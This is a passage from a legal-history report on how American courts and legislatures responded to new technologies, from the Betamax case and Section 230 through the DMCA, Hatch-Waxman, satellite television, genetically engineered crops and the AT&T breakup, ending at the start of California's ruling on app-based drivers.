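Neither side would accept the other's bill. The studios, record companies, songwriters and film unions opposed a free exemption, and the electronics industry opposed a royalty. The lobbying sheet called the royalty a "political hot potato" and claimed that 10 million Americans used a recorder. That is more than three people for each machine in Wallace's estimate, so the figure probably includes whole families.

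The evidence of harm was also weak for video. Jonathan Rose, an assistant attorney general, testified for the Reagan administration in June 1982 (Reagan Library, *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (4)*). He thought audio taping was hurting the record industry, whose unit sales had fallen from 726 million to 594 million in three years, and urged Congress to create a royalty on taping. For video, he suggested waiting until someone could measure the damage. He also warned that any royalty would charge people who recorded only their own home movies.

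The third reason was the pending appeal. The Supreme Court had taken the case ten days before Rose testified, and Samuelson says Congress decided to wait. Mathias and Edwards tried again in January 1983 with a bill that left the royalty to private negotiation, backed by binding arbitration. The Senate held another hearing that October, and the Court ruled three months later.

### Why this was not an override

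Congress did not rescue the video recorder. The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Sony's Betamax on appeal after 27 months, and no statute changed the rule. Sony never had to pay damages or stop selling recorders in the meantime, because the case reached the Supreme Court before the trial court had chosen a remedy.

After the Supreme Court's decision, the studios rather than the recorder makers needed a statute, as the music publishers had in 1908 and the program owners in 1974. Stevens invited Congress to look again at the technology, while Blackmun complained that the majority had given it little reason to. This time Congress did not make the winning industry pay. Recorder makers had nothing to gain from a bargain because they faced no federal restrictions like those that had pushed the cable companies to negotiate.

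In 1984 Congress passed one part of the 1983 package, barring shops from renting out records without permission, but it never passed the matching bill for videocassettes. In 1986 Valenti asked the Senate to require a device in every recorder that would stop people from copying one cassette onto another. He said it would cost less than 15 cents a unit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986). In 1998 Congress adopted something similar, requiring new VHS recorders to respond to a copy-protection signal, but the same law banned using the signal to block taping of free broadcasts. The right to time-shift has now lasted almost 43 years.

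### Did popularity decide it?

Copyhype (2014), a blog that is skeptical of copyright's critics, calls it a fable that Hollywood tried to stop a machine people loved, lost, and then made a fortune from home video. The record does not show that judges simply gave way to a popular product. In the lower courts, Sony won when about 1% of households had a recorder and lost when just under 4% did. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, about 5 million households owned one, according to Samuelson, or about 6%. Most of the growth came after the ruling. Terra Media's *1982 predictions* gives a figure of 62.6% of homes with television by 1990.

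The justices' private papers show that Sony came close to losing, and Band (2026), in *Three Decades of Supreme Court Copyright Decisions*, describes the outcome as "anything but inevitable." Five of the nine justices voted not to hear the case, according to the University of Michigan's *The Betamax Case*, but only four votes are needed to take a case. After the first argument, in January 1983, most of the justices leaned toward holding Sony liable. Project DISCO, drawing on Justice Marshall's papers, reports that Justice O'Connor had trouble with Blackmun's draft opinion, began working with Stevens and eventually became his fifth vote.

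The arguments in those papers were mostly about law and evidence. Stevens's memo to Blackmun began with privacy in the home. Patry (2005) quotes a letter in which Justice Powell told Blackmun that Stevens's argument about single copies made the question harder for him, though Powell dissented. In June 1983 another justice objected that Blackmun's draft dismissed the trial court's findings on harm. None of these arguments depended directly on how many people owned a recorder, but the privacy argument is stronger when millions of people tape at home, and Stevens's opinion mentions "the millions of people who watch television every day." Widespread ownership may have helped Sony, but because a single vote decided the case, the papers cannot show that it did.

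The recorder's popularity had a clearer effect on the remedy. The trial court called a ban extremely harsh, the Ninth Circuit suggested a royalty instead, and Blackmun thought a broad ban unlikely even if Sony lost. The wait for a final ruling also helped the recorder, since at least 2 million more households bought one between the two appeals decisions.

The effect was even stronger in Congress. Members introduced exemptions within two days, and even the studios' bills protected viewers. Rose told the House that trying to detect home taping would be "impractical, if not Orwellian." But the number of people who taped did not produce a statute. A consumer survey by Warner Communications found that 39 million people bought blank audio tapes for copying music in 1980, more than ten times the number of video recorders a year later. Congress did not legislate on home music copying until 1992.

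### The bargain over digital tape

Congress finally acted because of digital audio tape, which let people copy a compact disc without any loss of quality. Record companies feared that perfect copies would increase home taping, according to OTA, the research office that advised Congress on technology. OTA's 1988 survey of 1,500 people found that about four in ten Americans taped music at home. In 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several music publishers sued Sony to keep the new recorders off the American market. The Betamax ruling did not clearly protect Sony this time, because the Court had approved taping a program to watch once, and people mostly taped music to keep it.

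So each side had something to fear from a judge, and they settled the suit by agreeing on a bill. The chairman of the House subcommittee called it a "dramatic compromise" at a hearing in February 1992, when it had 57 cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The Audio Home Recording Act became law that October. It had three main parts:

- Manufacturers and importers pay a levy of 2% of the price of a digital audio recorder, usually capped at $8, and 3% of the price of blank digital tapes and discs. The money goes to record companies, performers, songwriters and publishers.
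- Every digital audio recorder must contain a serial copy management system, which allows copies of an original recording but blocks copies of those copies.
- Copyright owners may not sue consumers for noncommercial music taping, or sue manufacturers for selling the recorders.

No court had ruled on digital tape, so this was not an override either. The parties used a statute to avoid a court ruling. They wrote it around one kind of machine, which few consumers bought. Rosenblatt and Singer find that the act's levies and restrictions on home CD recorders had "virtually no impact" on the music industry.

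## How did online services escape the court rulings of the early 1990s?

Online services went to Congress after losing in court, whereas the makers of digital tape recorders got their statute before any court had ruled on their machines. Between 1993 and 1995, one judge held that the owner of a small service had infringed copyright because his customers uploaded pictures, and another held that a large service was legally responsible for a customer's libel, as a newspaper would be. Congress reversed the libel ruling in 1996 and protected services from most copyright damages in 1998. Both protections have lasted for more than 25 years.

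### Copies that nobody meant to make

The first ruling was about computer repair. MAI Systems made computers, wrote their operating systems and sold maintenance. Peak Computer competed for the maintenance work. When a Peak technician switched on a customer's MAI computer to read its error log, the machine loaded the operating system into its working memory. MAI's license covered the customer's use of that software but not Peak's. In *MAI Systems Corp. v. Peak Computer, Inc.* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that loading the program made a copy and that Peak had infringed. The ruling let a software company decide who could repair a computer that someone else owned.

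The ruling also threatened online services, because every file a customer posts passes through the service's own computers. If each pass makes a copy, the service may be infringing constantly, and copyright law doesn't excuse accidental infringement.

George Frena ran a bulletin-board service, a computer that customers dialed into by telephone to exchange messages and files. According to *A Speedbump on the Information Superhighway* (Eisenberg, 2013), his customers uploaded 170 photographs from 50 issues of *Playboy* without his knowledge. Frena deleted the pictures after Playboy sued, but Judge Schlesinger (1993), in *Playboy Enterprises, Inc. v. Frena*, still found him liable for distributing and displaying them. The judge wrote that "even an innocent infringer is liable for infringement" (quoted by the lawyer Martin Samson) and that innocence matters only when a court sets damages. Under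 that rule, a service with millions of customers could owe damages for files that nobody on its staff had seen.

A federal judge in California was soon more lenient. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic of the church, posted long extracts from the writings of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an internet discussion group. He went online through a bulletin board that its owner ran from home for about 500 customers, and the board connected to the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. Each message stayed on Netcom's computers for eleven days while the software passed it on. The owners of Hubbard's copyrights asked Netcom to cut Erlich off. Netcom refused, and they sued.

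Judge Whyte (1995), in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc*, accepted that after *MAI*, Netcom's computers had clearly made copies. But he held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", and Netcom had only set up a system that copied everything automatically. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use. Without the volition requirement, he reasoned, every computer in the world that relayed Erlich's message would also be infringing.

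Netcom was still at risk for what it did after the copyright owners complained. Whyte held that it would be liable for contributing to the infringement if it knew that Erlich was infringing, could easily have canceled his messages, and left them up. He left that question for a trial and refused to issue an injunction in the meantime. He added that a service would not be liable for leaving a post up if it could not reasonably verify the complaint, for example because the user had a plausible claim to fair use.

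Whyte's opinion did not bind other courts, so in late 1995 an online service could not be sure which rule a court would apply. But the opinion shows that judges were already moving away from *Frena* three years before Congress acted.

### Prodigy and the penalty for moderating

Under libel law, as Samson explains, a publisher that repeats a libel is as liable as the person who first made it, while a distributor such as a bookstore or library is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of it. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it had little control over what appeared on its system.

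Prodigy, CompuServe's rival, had at least two million subscribers and advertised itself as a service for families. In 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused a Long Island brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain ruled on May 24 that Prodigy was a publisher because it had content guidelines, software that scanned messages for offensive words, and "Board Leaders" who could delete posts. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day. Ain held that the company had chosen "to gain the benefits of editorial control" and had to accept the greater liability.

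Ain considered the objection that his ruling would push other services to stop moderating. He thought the market would pay enough for a family-friendly service to cover the extra risk. He also noted that a bill pending in Congress might override his decision.

The case never reached a trial on whether the accusations were false. In late October 1995 Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit, and Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had hurt the firm's reputation, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). The firm agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request that Ain withdraw his ruling. Ain denied the request in December, so the ruling stood.

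### Section 230

Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote the provision that became Section 230 of the Communications Act. Cox (2020) recalls that he started work on it after reading news reports about the Prodigy ruling. He used both CompuServe and Prodigy and preferred Prodigy, which moderated, and he thought the ruling would lead every service to allow anything.

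Their proposal also competed with a harsher one. In June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 for an amendment by Senator James Exon that made it a crime to put indecent material online where minors could see it. In August the House voted 420 to 4 for the Cox-Wyden amendment, which was meant to help parents and online services screen out such material themselves. The final bill contained both, because senators who had just voted against pornography did not want to be seen changing their minds.

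President Clinton signed Section 230 into law on February 8, 1996, eight and a half months after Ain's ruling. In their report on the final text, House and Senate negotiators wrote that one specific purpose was "to overrule Stratton-Oakmont v. Prodigy and any other similar decisions" that treated a service as the publisher of other people's words because it had restricted access to objectionable material. They believed such decisions undermined a federal policy of letting parents control what their children see.

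Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects services from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. It overrides conflicting state laws but not federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it offered no protection against copyright claims like those Frena and Netcom faced.

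Section 230's first protection did more than reverse Justice Ain's ruling. Under the old law, even CompuServe would have been liable for a libel it knew about. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service that leaves a libel up after the victim complains. Services that moderated had asked only for the same treatment as CompuServe, but services ended up with more protection than CompuServe had had, whether or not they moderated.

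It is less clear whether the industry obtained this by lobbying. Cox says that no company or lobbyist contacted him and that he and Wyden heard nothing from Prodigy or CompuServe at any stage. He was writing 24 years later to rebut critics who called the law a favor to technology companies, so his account is not neutral. It does fit the conference report, which justifies the provision by its benefits to families and says little about the finances of online services. Those services were fortunate that, in 1996, protecting them from lawsuits was also a way for Congress to act on pornography.

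Online services were fortunate again the next year, when the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions on First Amendment grounds in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). They kept their protection but were freed from the burden Congress had attached to it, which Congress could not restore by an ordinary statute.

Prodigy might have won without Congress. An impostor had sent vulgar messages through Prodigy in the name of a teenager, who sued the company. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co.* (1999), New York's highest court held under the state's ordinary libel law that Prodigy had not published the messages, even though Prodigy reserved the right to screen for bad language. Ain's ruling against Prodigy came from a trial court and would probably have failed on appeal within a few years. Section 230 brought relief sooner and extended it to every state, but the court limit it removed was weak.

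### The bargain of 1998

Copyright took longer because the opposition was stronger. In 1995 a Clinton administration task force on the internet concluded that it was too early to reduce any service's liability for infringement. Film studios, record companies and publishers agreed.

In December 1996 negotiators in Geneva concluded two copyright treaties, which required countries to protect the digital locks that copyright owners put on their works. The owners needed Congress to pass a bill implementing the treaties, so telephone companies and online services such as America Online had leverage. They would not support the bill unless it also limited their liability. In early 1998 Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had the two sides negotiate for about three months. The Senate passed the result 99 to 0 in May, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) became law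 on October 28. The act implemented the treaties and added a new Section 512 to the copyright statute (Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026, *A Brief History of Copyright Revision*).

Section 512 contains the safe harbor. It covers four activities: carrying data, storing temporary copies to speed up delivery, hosting files for users, and linking to material elsewhere. Carriers such as Netcom have the fewest conditions to meet. For a host such as Frena, the process works like this:

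1. The host names an agent to receive complaints, registers the agent with the Copyright Office and publishes the contact details. It also adopts a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and tells its users about it.
2. A copyright owner who finds an infringing file sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the work and says where the file is. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and the sender must swear, under penalty of perjury, to having authority to act for the owner.
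3. The host promptly removes the file or blocks access to it, and tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may send back a counter-notice, which swears to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court.
5. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner. It restores the file 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner reports having sued the user.

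A host that follows these steps owes no copyright damages, and the user cannot sue it for the removal. It does not have to search its system for infringement. It loses the safe harbor if it leaves a file up despite knowing that the file infringes, or knowing facts that make the infringement obvious. It also loses this protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Courts can still order a host to close an infringer's account.

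Section 512 is close to Whyte's approach in *Netcom*. Both excuse automatic copying and hold a service responsible once it learns of a problem, but they differ in doubtful cases. Whyte would have excused a service that left up a post with a plausible claim to fair use. Under Section 512, that service gives up the safe harbor and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, so the cautious choice is to remove the post and leave the user to object. This puts the burden on users, who were not included in the main negotiations.

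Copyright owners got Section 1201, which applies even when nobody infringes a copyright. It prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to a work. It also prohibits making or selling tools designed mainly to break either these locks or locks that prevent copying. Libraries and universities complained that this would block lawful uses, so Congress had the Librarian of Congress consider temporary exemptions every three years. Those exemptions cover people who break access locks, but not people who sell them the tools.

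Section 1201 of the DMCA gave the studios part of what they had failed to get in the Betamax case. When they sued over a program that unlocked DVDs, the trial judge in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000) held that the Betamax rule on substantial lawful uses was no defense under the new statute. The DMCA thus narrowed the Betamax ruling in Hollywood's favor, in addition to reversing the earlier rulings against online services.

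The same act dealt with *MAI* in a few lines. The owner or lessee of a computer may now let a repair company switch it on, even though that copies software into memory, if the company uses the copy for nothing else and destroys it when the work is done. Independent repair companies had waited five and a half years for this change. Congress kept the broader holding that loading a program into memory makes a copy, and courts still apply it outside computer repair. *Frena*'s rule had lasted almost five years, and it ended only for services that meet the safe harbor's conditions.

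### Attempts to narrow the copyright safe harbor

YouTube, which opened to the public in 2005, was the hardest test of the safe harbor. By the time Google bought it in 2006, the site had about 50 million users and carried almost half of all video traffic on the internet, according to Rosenblatt and Singer. Many users uploaded television clips and music videos they did not own. YouTube took down files on request, as Section 512 requires.

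Viacom, the owner of MTV and Paramount Pictures, sued YouTube for $1 billion in March 2007, arguing that YouTube knew its site was full of infringing clips. The district court ruled for YouTube in 2010. In 2012 the appeals court agreed that a service does not lose the safe harbor just because it is generally aware of infringement, but held that a jury might find that YouTube had known about particular clips. It sent the case back, the district court ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

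YouTube had meanwhile begun to pay music companies voluntarily. Under a 2006 deal, Warner Music supplied its catalog so that YouTube's software could recognize Warner songs in users' videos, and the two companies shared the advertising money. Other owners later made similar deals, but the safe harbor weakened their bargaining position. The music industry complains that because YouTube can offer users' uploads until someone objects, owners must accept whatever rate it proposes, and that the rate is far below what subscription services pay.

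In 2020 the Copyright Office reported that court decisions had tilted the balance Congress struck in 1998 toward online services. It suggested that Congress reconsider how much a service must know before it loses protection. Congress has not done so, and Rosenblatt and Singer trace a series of failed bills:

- In 2012 two bills against foreign piracy sites, known as SOPA and PIPA, collapsed after technology companies opposed them.
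- A 2021 proposal would have required services to keep a file from reappearing once an owner had complained about it.
- A 2022 bill, which reappeared in the House in 2023, would have had the Copyright Office designate recognition technology that services must accommodate.

The European Union did tighten its law, with a 2019 directive that makes services like YouTube responsible for licensing copyrighted material in users' uploads. Music companies in Europe have since obtained higher rates. Rosenblatt and Singer also think American copyright owners stopped pressing for changes partly because generative AI became a more urgent concern.

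The Supreme Court then moved the law further toward the services. Record companies had proved that the internet provider Cox Communications (unconnected with Christopher Cox) kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers. The appeals court threw out the companies' $1 billion award but upheld the finding that Cox contributed to infringement. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed that finding. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encourages infringement or offers a service tailored to it, and that knowing about customers' infringement is not enough.

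That weakens the system Congress built in 1998. Section 512 protects services from liability if they remove files and close accounts. An access provider that is already unlikely to be liable has much less reason to comply. Hosts still face other copyright claims, such as claims that they profited from infringement they could control, so they have more reason than access providers to keep honoring notices.

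Copyright owners now need a statute, as the music publishers did in 1908. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told a Senate hearing on May 12, 2026 that the Cox decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law". She suggested that Congress could write contributory infringement into the statute or let courts issue injunctions against providers that have done nothing wrong. On June 30 a House subcommittee discussed orders that would require internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (Legis1, 2026) reports that members of both parties were sympathetic, but no legislation followed immediately.

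### The campaign against Section 230

Section 230 has many more opponents than Section 512, but Congress has significantly narrowed it only once. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that it barred a suit by sex-trafficking victims against Backpage, a classified-advertising site, and in 2018 Congress removed the protection for certain sex-trafficking claims. Cox thinks the court misread the law, because Backpage had allegedly helped to write the advertisements, and Section 230 has never protected a service for content it helped to create. Other courts have enforced that limit, which is also why people dispute whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes.

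Many critics of Section 230 on the left say that large platforms remove too little, while many on the right say that they remove too much. Repealing platforms' protection from liability for other people's words would mostly address the first complaint but could worsen the second by making platforms more cautious. This may be why anger in both parties has produced so little legislation. In December 2025 a group of senators led by Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal the whole section two years after the bill became law, which would force Congress to agree on a replacement or do without one. Neither chamber had passed a repeal by the section's 30th anniversary in February 2026.

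Repealing Section 230 would not automatically restore *Stratton Oakmont*, because state courts would have to decide again what libel law requires of an online service. New York's highest court has already rejected much of the reasoning in that case. Services could also argue that the First Amendment protects their decisions about what to host. In *Section 230*, a study for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect that defense to defeat some claims but to protect services less than the statute does.

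## Which court orders against new products and business models did legislatures lift?

While online services went to Congress mainly to escape damages, other new industries wanted relief from rulings that stopped them from testing a product, serving customers or entering a market. Congress lifted such limits for generic drug makers, satellite television companies and the regional telephone companies, and California's voters did so for ride-hailing and delivery apps. Genetically engineered crops were different. A federal judge stopped farmers from planting a new kind of alfalfa until the government had studied its risks, and the government finished that study more than two years before Congress passed a law on such crops.

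### Generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug that another company can sell once the patent expires. The copy needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the early 1980s approval could take more than two years. If a generic company couldn't begin its tests until the patent expired, the brand company would have the market to itself for those additional years.

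Roche's patent on the sleeping pill Dalmane ran until January 17, 1984. In mid-1983 Bolar, a generic drug maker, bought five kilograms of the active ingredient abroad to start testing early. Roche sued. A trial court in New York ruled for Bolar in October because the quantity was small and Bolar would earn nothing from it until the patent had expired. In *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co.* (1984), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed on April 23. Patent law forbids anyone to make, use or sell an invention without permission, and the court held that testing was a use. An old exception let people experiment with an invention out of curiosity or for amusement, but Bolar was experimenting for business. Bolar also asked for a new exception in the public interest. The judges refused because Congress was already considering bills on the subject, and they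 quoted the three-month-old Betamax opinion, which said that courts should not apply laws that have not yet been written.

The ruling did Bolar little harm. The patent had expired during the appeal, so a ban on further use would have been pointless. Roche wanted the trial court to order Bolar's test data destroyed, but the appeals court suggested that damages would be enough. The ruling was a bigger problem for other generic companies that planned to test drugs still under patent.

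Lietzan (2018), in *The History and Political Economy of the Hatch-Waxman Amendments*, shows that generic companies were lobbying Congress by then. A California court had treated testing as patent infringement in July 1982, and in March 1983 the Supreme Court held that each generic copy needs its own FDA approval. For most drugs approved since 1962, that meant repeating the original company's trials on patients. The generic companies formed a new lobbying group, allied with the consumer organization Public Citizen, and took their case to Representative Henry Waxman of California.

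The brand companies wanted a statute too. Trials and FDA review used up years of each patent, and in September 1982 a bill to restore that time had fallen five votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. Waxman's bill dealt with both complaints. He circulated a full draft in early April 1984 that already included an exemption for testing. The *Bolar* ruling came later that month, so it didn't prompt the exemption, but it meant the exemption would reverse an appeals court.

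The ruling also gave the brand companies a constitutional argument. The ten largest said that Congress would be taking their property without compensation if it let competitors use an invention before the patent expired. In August, Waxman and Senator Orrin Hatch made several concessions, partly to answer objections like this one. They let companies extend later patents on a drug as well as the first, and protected the trial data for a wholly new drug for five years. They also made the FDA wait 30 months instead of 18 if a brand company sues over a challenge to its patent. The House then passed the bill 362 to 0, and President Reagan signed it on September 24, 1984.

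Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a generic company may test a patented drug to seek approval, and it may rely on the brand company's trials if it shows that its copy is equivalent. The brand company recovers half of the patent time it lost to clinical trials, but the extension cannot exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of patent life after approval. For example, leaving aside the FDA's own review time, a drug that spent six years in trials and had ten years of patent left at approval would gain three years. If it had twelve years left, the 14-year limit would reduce the gain to two.

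Lietzan argues that the generic companies won and the brand companies lost, though most accounts describe the act as a compromise that helped both. The act let generic companies test their copies while a drug was still under patent and rely on other companies' trials, neither of which they could do the day before. The brand industry's chief negotiator told her that he had "no leverage", and Hatch had warned the industry that the generic provisions would pass with or without its support. Her comparison is persuasive for 1984. But the brand companies did get longer patents, which they had failed to win in 1982, and patients wait longer for cheap copies of any drug with an extension.

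### Satellite television

A 1988 statute gave satellite companies a compulsory license to carry network stations from distant cities. The fee was later 27 cents a month per subscriber for each signal. The license covered only "unserved households", meaning homes where an ordinary rooftop antenna could not pick up a signal of the strength the FCC calls grade B. Local stations depended on this limit because they sell advertising around the same network shows.

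PrimeTime 24 sold packages of distant stations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retransmission of Network Programming Under the Satellite Home Viewer Act* (1999), the company asked customers whether their picture was acceptable instead of measuring the signal. CBS and Fox sued in March 1997. On May 12, 1998, a federal court in Miami held that a customer's opinion of the picture was irrelevant because Congress had considered and rejected such a test. The court ordered PrimeTime 24 to cut off every ineligible household that had signed up since the suit began.

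The order affected about a million subscribers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (1999). The broadcasters had given up their claim to damages before trial, so they won only the injunction. On December 30 the court made the injunction permanent and extended it to older customers, who would lose their channels by the end of April 1999. The Commerce Department had already urged the FCC to reconsider who counted as unserved, warning that millions of households could lose network programs.

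Congress had to act anyway, because the satellite license was due to expire on December 31, 1999. The House passed its version of the new law by 422 votes to 1, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. The final act, attached to a spending bill, became law on November 29, 1999. Customers who had lost their channels since July 1998, or who still had them at the end of October 1999, could receive them until the end of 2004. Satellite companies also gained a license to carry local stations within those stations' own markets, which let them compete with cable for city viewers. In exchange, they accepted the same obligations to local stations that cable had acquired in 1992.

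Congress gave PrimeTime 24's customers relief but kept the rule the company had broken, including the limit to unserved households and the grade B test. It also added a fine of $50,000 for each knowing and willful violation. In 2006 an appeals court enforced the rule against EchoStar, which sold the DISH satellite service, by ordering a nationwide ban on its distant network channels. EchoStar had used faulty methods from 1996 to 2002 to decide who was eligible. The trial judge had preferred to make EchoStar recheck its customers, but the appeals court held that the statute required a permanent injunction for any company with a pattern of violations.

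Members of Congress introduced seven bills to soften that ban in the weeks around its start on December 1, 2006, and four more in the next Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CBS Broadcasting v. EchoStar* (2007). EchoStar had to wait until May 2010, when Congress let it apply for a waiver if it would offer local channels in all 210 American television markets. Congress probably felt less urgency than in 1999, when millions of households faced losing their network channels, because by 2006 most EchoStar customers could get their local stations by satellite.

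### Genetically engineered crops

Monsanto engineered alfalfa and sugar beets to survive its weedkiller Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The Department of Agriculture approved both for unrestricted planting in 2005, after short assessments that found no significant effect on the environment. Opponents, including the advocacy group Center for Food Safety, sued the department under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a full environmental impact statement before a federal agency takes a major action that will significantly affect the environment. They mainly feared that pollen would carry the engineered gene into ordinary crops, which would hurt organic farmers and exporters.

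According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deregulating Genetically Engineered Alfalfa and Sugar Beets*, a federal judge in California found in the alfalfa case that the department had not studied this risk closely enough, though he did not find that the alfalfa was dangerous. He ordered the full study, voided the approval, and prohibited new planting after March 30, 2007, but let farmers who had already planted keep their fields. The department had proposed allowing planting to continue under conditions such as minimum distances from ordinary seed fields. The judge refused because that would have meant approving the crop a second time without the study.

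The Supreme Court rejected the planting ban by seven votes to one on June 21, 2010, according to SCOTUSblog's *Monsanto Company v. Geertson Seed Farms*. Before issuing an injunction, a judge must consider whether money would be an adequate remedy, whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm, which side would suffer more, and where the public interest lies. The justices held that the ban failed all four tests. It had stopped the department from trying a partial approval with safeguards, and the plaintiffs could have challenged such an approval if the department had granted one. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought a judge could reasonably block a novel threat to the environment, especially since engineered genes had already reached other crops.

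Farmers still could not plant the alfalfa until the department acted, because nobody had appealed the part of the order that voided its approval. More than 70 members of the House asked the department for a partial approval in time for the fall planting, but did not get one. The department published its study on December 16, 2010, after receiving 244,000 comments on the draft, and gave the alfalfa full approval on January 27, 2011. Courts later upheld that decision. The review had kept the crop out of new fields for almost four years, including seven months after Monsanto won in the Supreme Court.

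The sugar beet plaintiffs waited much longer to ask for a ban, and the delay hurt their case. By the 2009 crop year, farmers were planting the engineered variety on about 95% of American beet acreage, and beets supply about half of the country's sugar. When the court found the same defect in the beet approval in September 2009, it let planting continue because farmers could not have bought enough ordinary seed. In August 2010 the judge concluded that the department was treating the review as a formality, and voided the approval for future crops. He later ordered the removal of seedlings that the department had allowed in the meantime, but an appeals court blocked the order. On February 4, 2011, less than six months after the judge voided the approval, the department let farmers plant again under conditions. It gave full approval in July 2012.

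A 2012 House spending bill would have required the department to issue permits whenever a court voided an approval, but it did not become law. The same idea became law on March 26, 2013, as Section 735 of a six-month spending law, Public Law 113-6. If a court voided an approval and a farmer asked, the secretary of agriculture had to grant a temporary permit immediately, with suitable conditions, until the department finished its review. The biotechnology industry called it the Farmer Assurance Provision, and its critics called it the Monsanto Protection Act. According to the Center for Food Safety's *Clearing Up the Misperception What Does the Monsanto Protection Act Do*, Congress included it at the request of Monsanto and the industry, in response to the center's court victories.

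By then both crops had full approval, so Section 735 had no order to lift. Moorhead (2013), in *Group says Monsanto law skirts courts, requires approval of genetically engineered seeds*, reported the industry's view that the provision only wrote into law powers the department had already used for sugar beets. Opponents pointed to the word "shall", which turned a power into a duty. The department asked its lawyers to examine the provision because it seemed to preempt judicial review and might be unenforceable. Those concerns may have been exaggerated, because the provision left courts free to void an approval and changed only what the secretary had to do next. The Supreme Court has usually let Congress change the law in that way.

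The provision was short-lived because it was in a temporary law. Senator Jon Tester of Montana, a farmer, tried to remove it in March but failed because it was part of a larger deal to fund the government. By September it had drawn a lot of bad publicity. When Congress next extended the department's funding, on October 16, it continued everything "except section 735", according to The Hagstrom Report's *CR leaves out 'Monsanto Protection Act'* (2013). Monsanto complained that meritless lawsuits had cost growers income though no one had shown any harm from the crops.

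The alfalfa case is the closest precedent for a court stopping the release of a new technology until someone has reviewed its safety. The judge had that power because federal law required an agency to study the seed before approving it. The United States has no comparable approval requirement for AI models, so a judge would need another legal basis to impose a similar pause on a frontier AI developer. The beet case suggests that a judge who would halt a product with few users may hesitate once a whole industry depends on it. A popular AI model can reach that point in months.

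### The telephone decree

The limits on the telephone industry lasted far longer. In the 1970s AT&T provided most local and nearly all long-distance telephone service in the United States and made most of the equipment. The Justice Department sued it under the antitrust laws in 1974. AT&T agreed to settle in January 1982, and Judge Harold Greene of the federal court in Washington approved the consent decree on August 24. At the start of 1984, AT&T separated from its local telephone companies, which were grouped into seven regional companies often called the Baby Bells.

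The decree barred the regional companies from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing, and information services such as electronic news and directories. A company that owned the only wires into people's homes could favor its own businesses over any rival that needed those wires. AT&T had negotiated these terms, so the regional companies started under restrictions they had not chosen.

Greene supervised the decree himself. To enter a closed market, a regional company had to show him that there was no substantial possibility it could use its local monopoly to impede competition there. In 1987 the Justice Department recommended lifting much of the decree, but Greene kept most of it. An appeals court made him reconsider the ban on information services, and he lifted it in 1991 with evident reluctance. The courts therefore removed one of the three main bans without Congress.

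The regional companies lobbied Congress throughout those years, but their opponents were also large and wealthy. AT&T and MCI did not want new competitors in long distance, and newspaper publishers feared losing classified advertising to electronic services. A bill to replace the decree passed the House 423 to 5 in 1994 but did not pass the Senate. The Telecommunications Act of February 8, 1996, which also contained Section 230, replaced the decree.

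The act ended Greene's supervision of the regional companies but did not free them completely. To sell long-distance service to its own local customers, a company had to satisfy a 14-point checklist, which required it to let competitors connect to its network and lease parts of it. The FCC, rather than a judge, decided whether it had done so, after consulting the Justice Department. The agency rejected the first applications and did not approve one until December 1999, for New York. It gave the last approval in December 2003, more than 21 years after Greene approved the decree.

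Congress did not reverse the breakup itself. Mergers later undid much of it, and in 2005 one of the regional companies, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

### App-based drivers

The app companies lost in court, then lost in the legislature, and won only when they went to the voters. On April 30, 2018, in *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court ruled on whether a delivery company's drivers were employees under the state's rules on minimum wages, overtime and breaks. It adopted what lawyers call the ABC test. A worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

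- The company does not control how the worker does the job.
- The work lies outside the company's usual business.
- The worker normally runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition was the hardest for Uber and Lyft, which called themselves technology companies but earned their money from rides.

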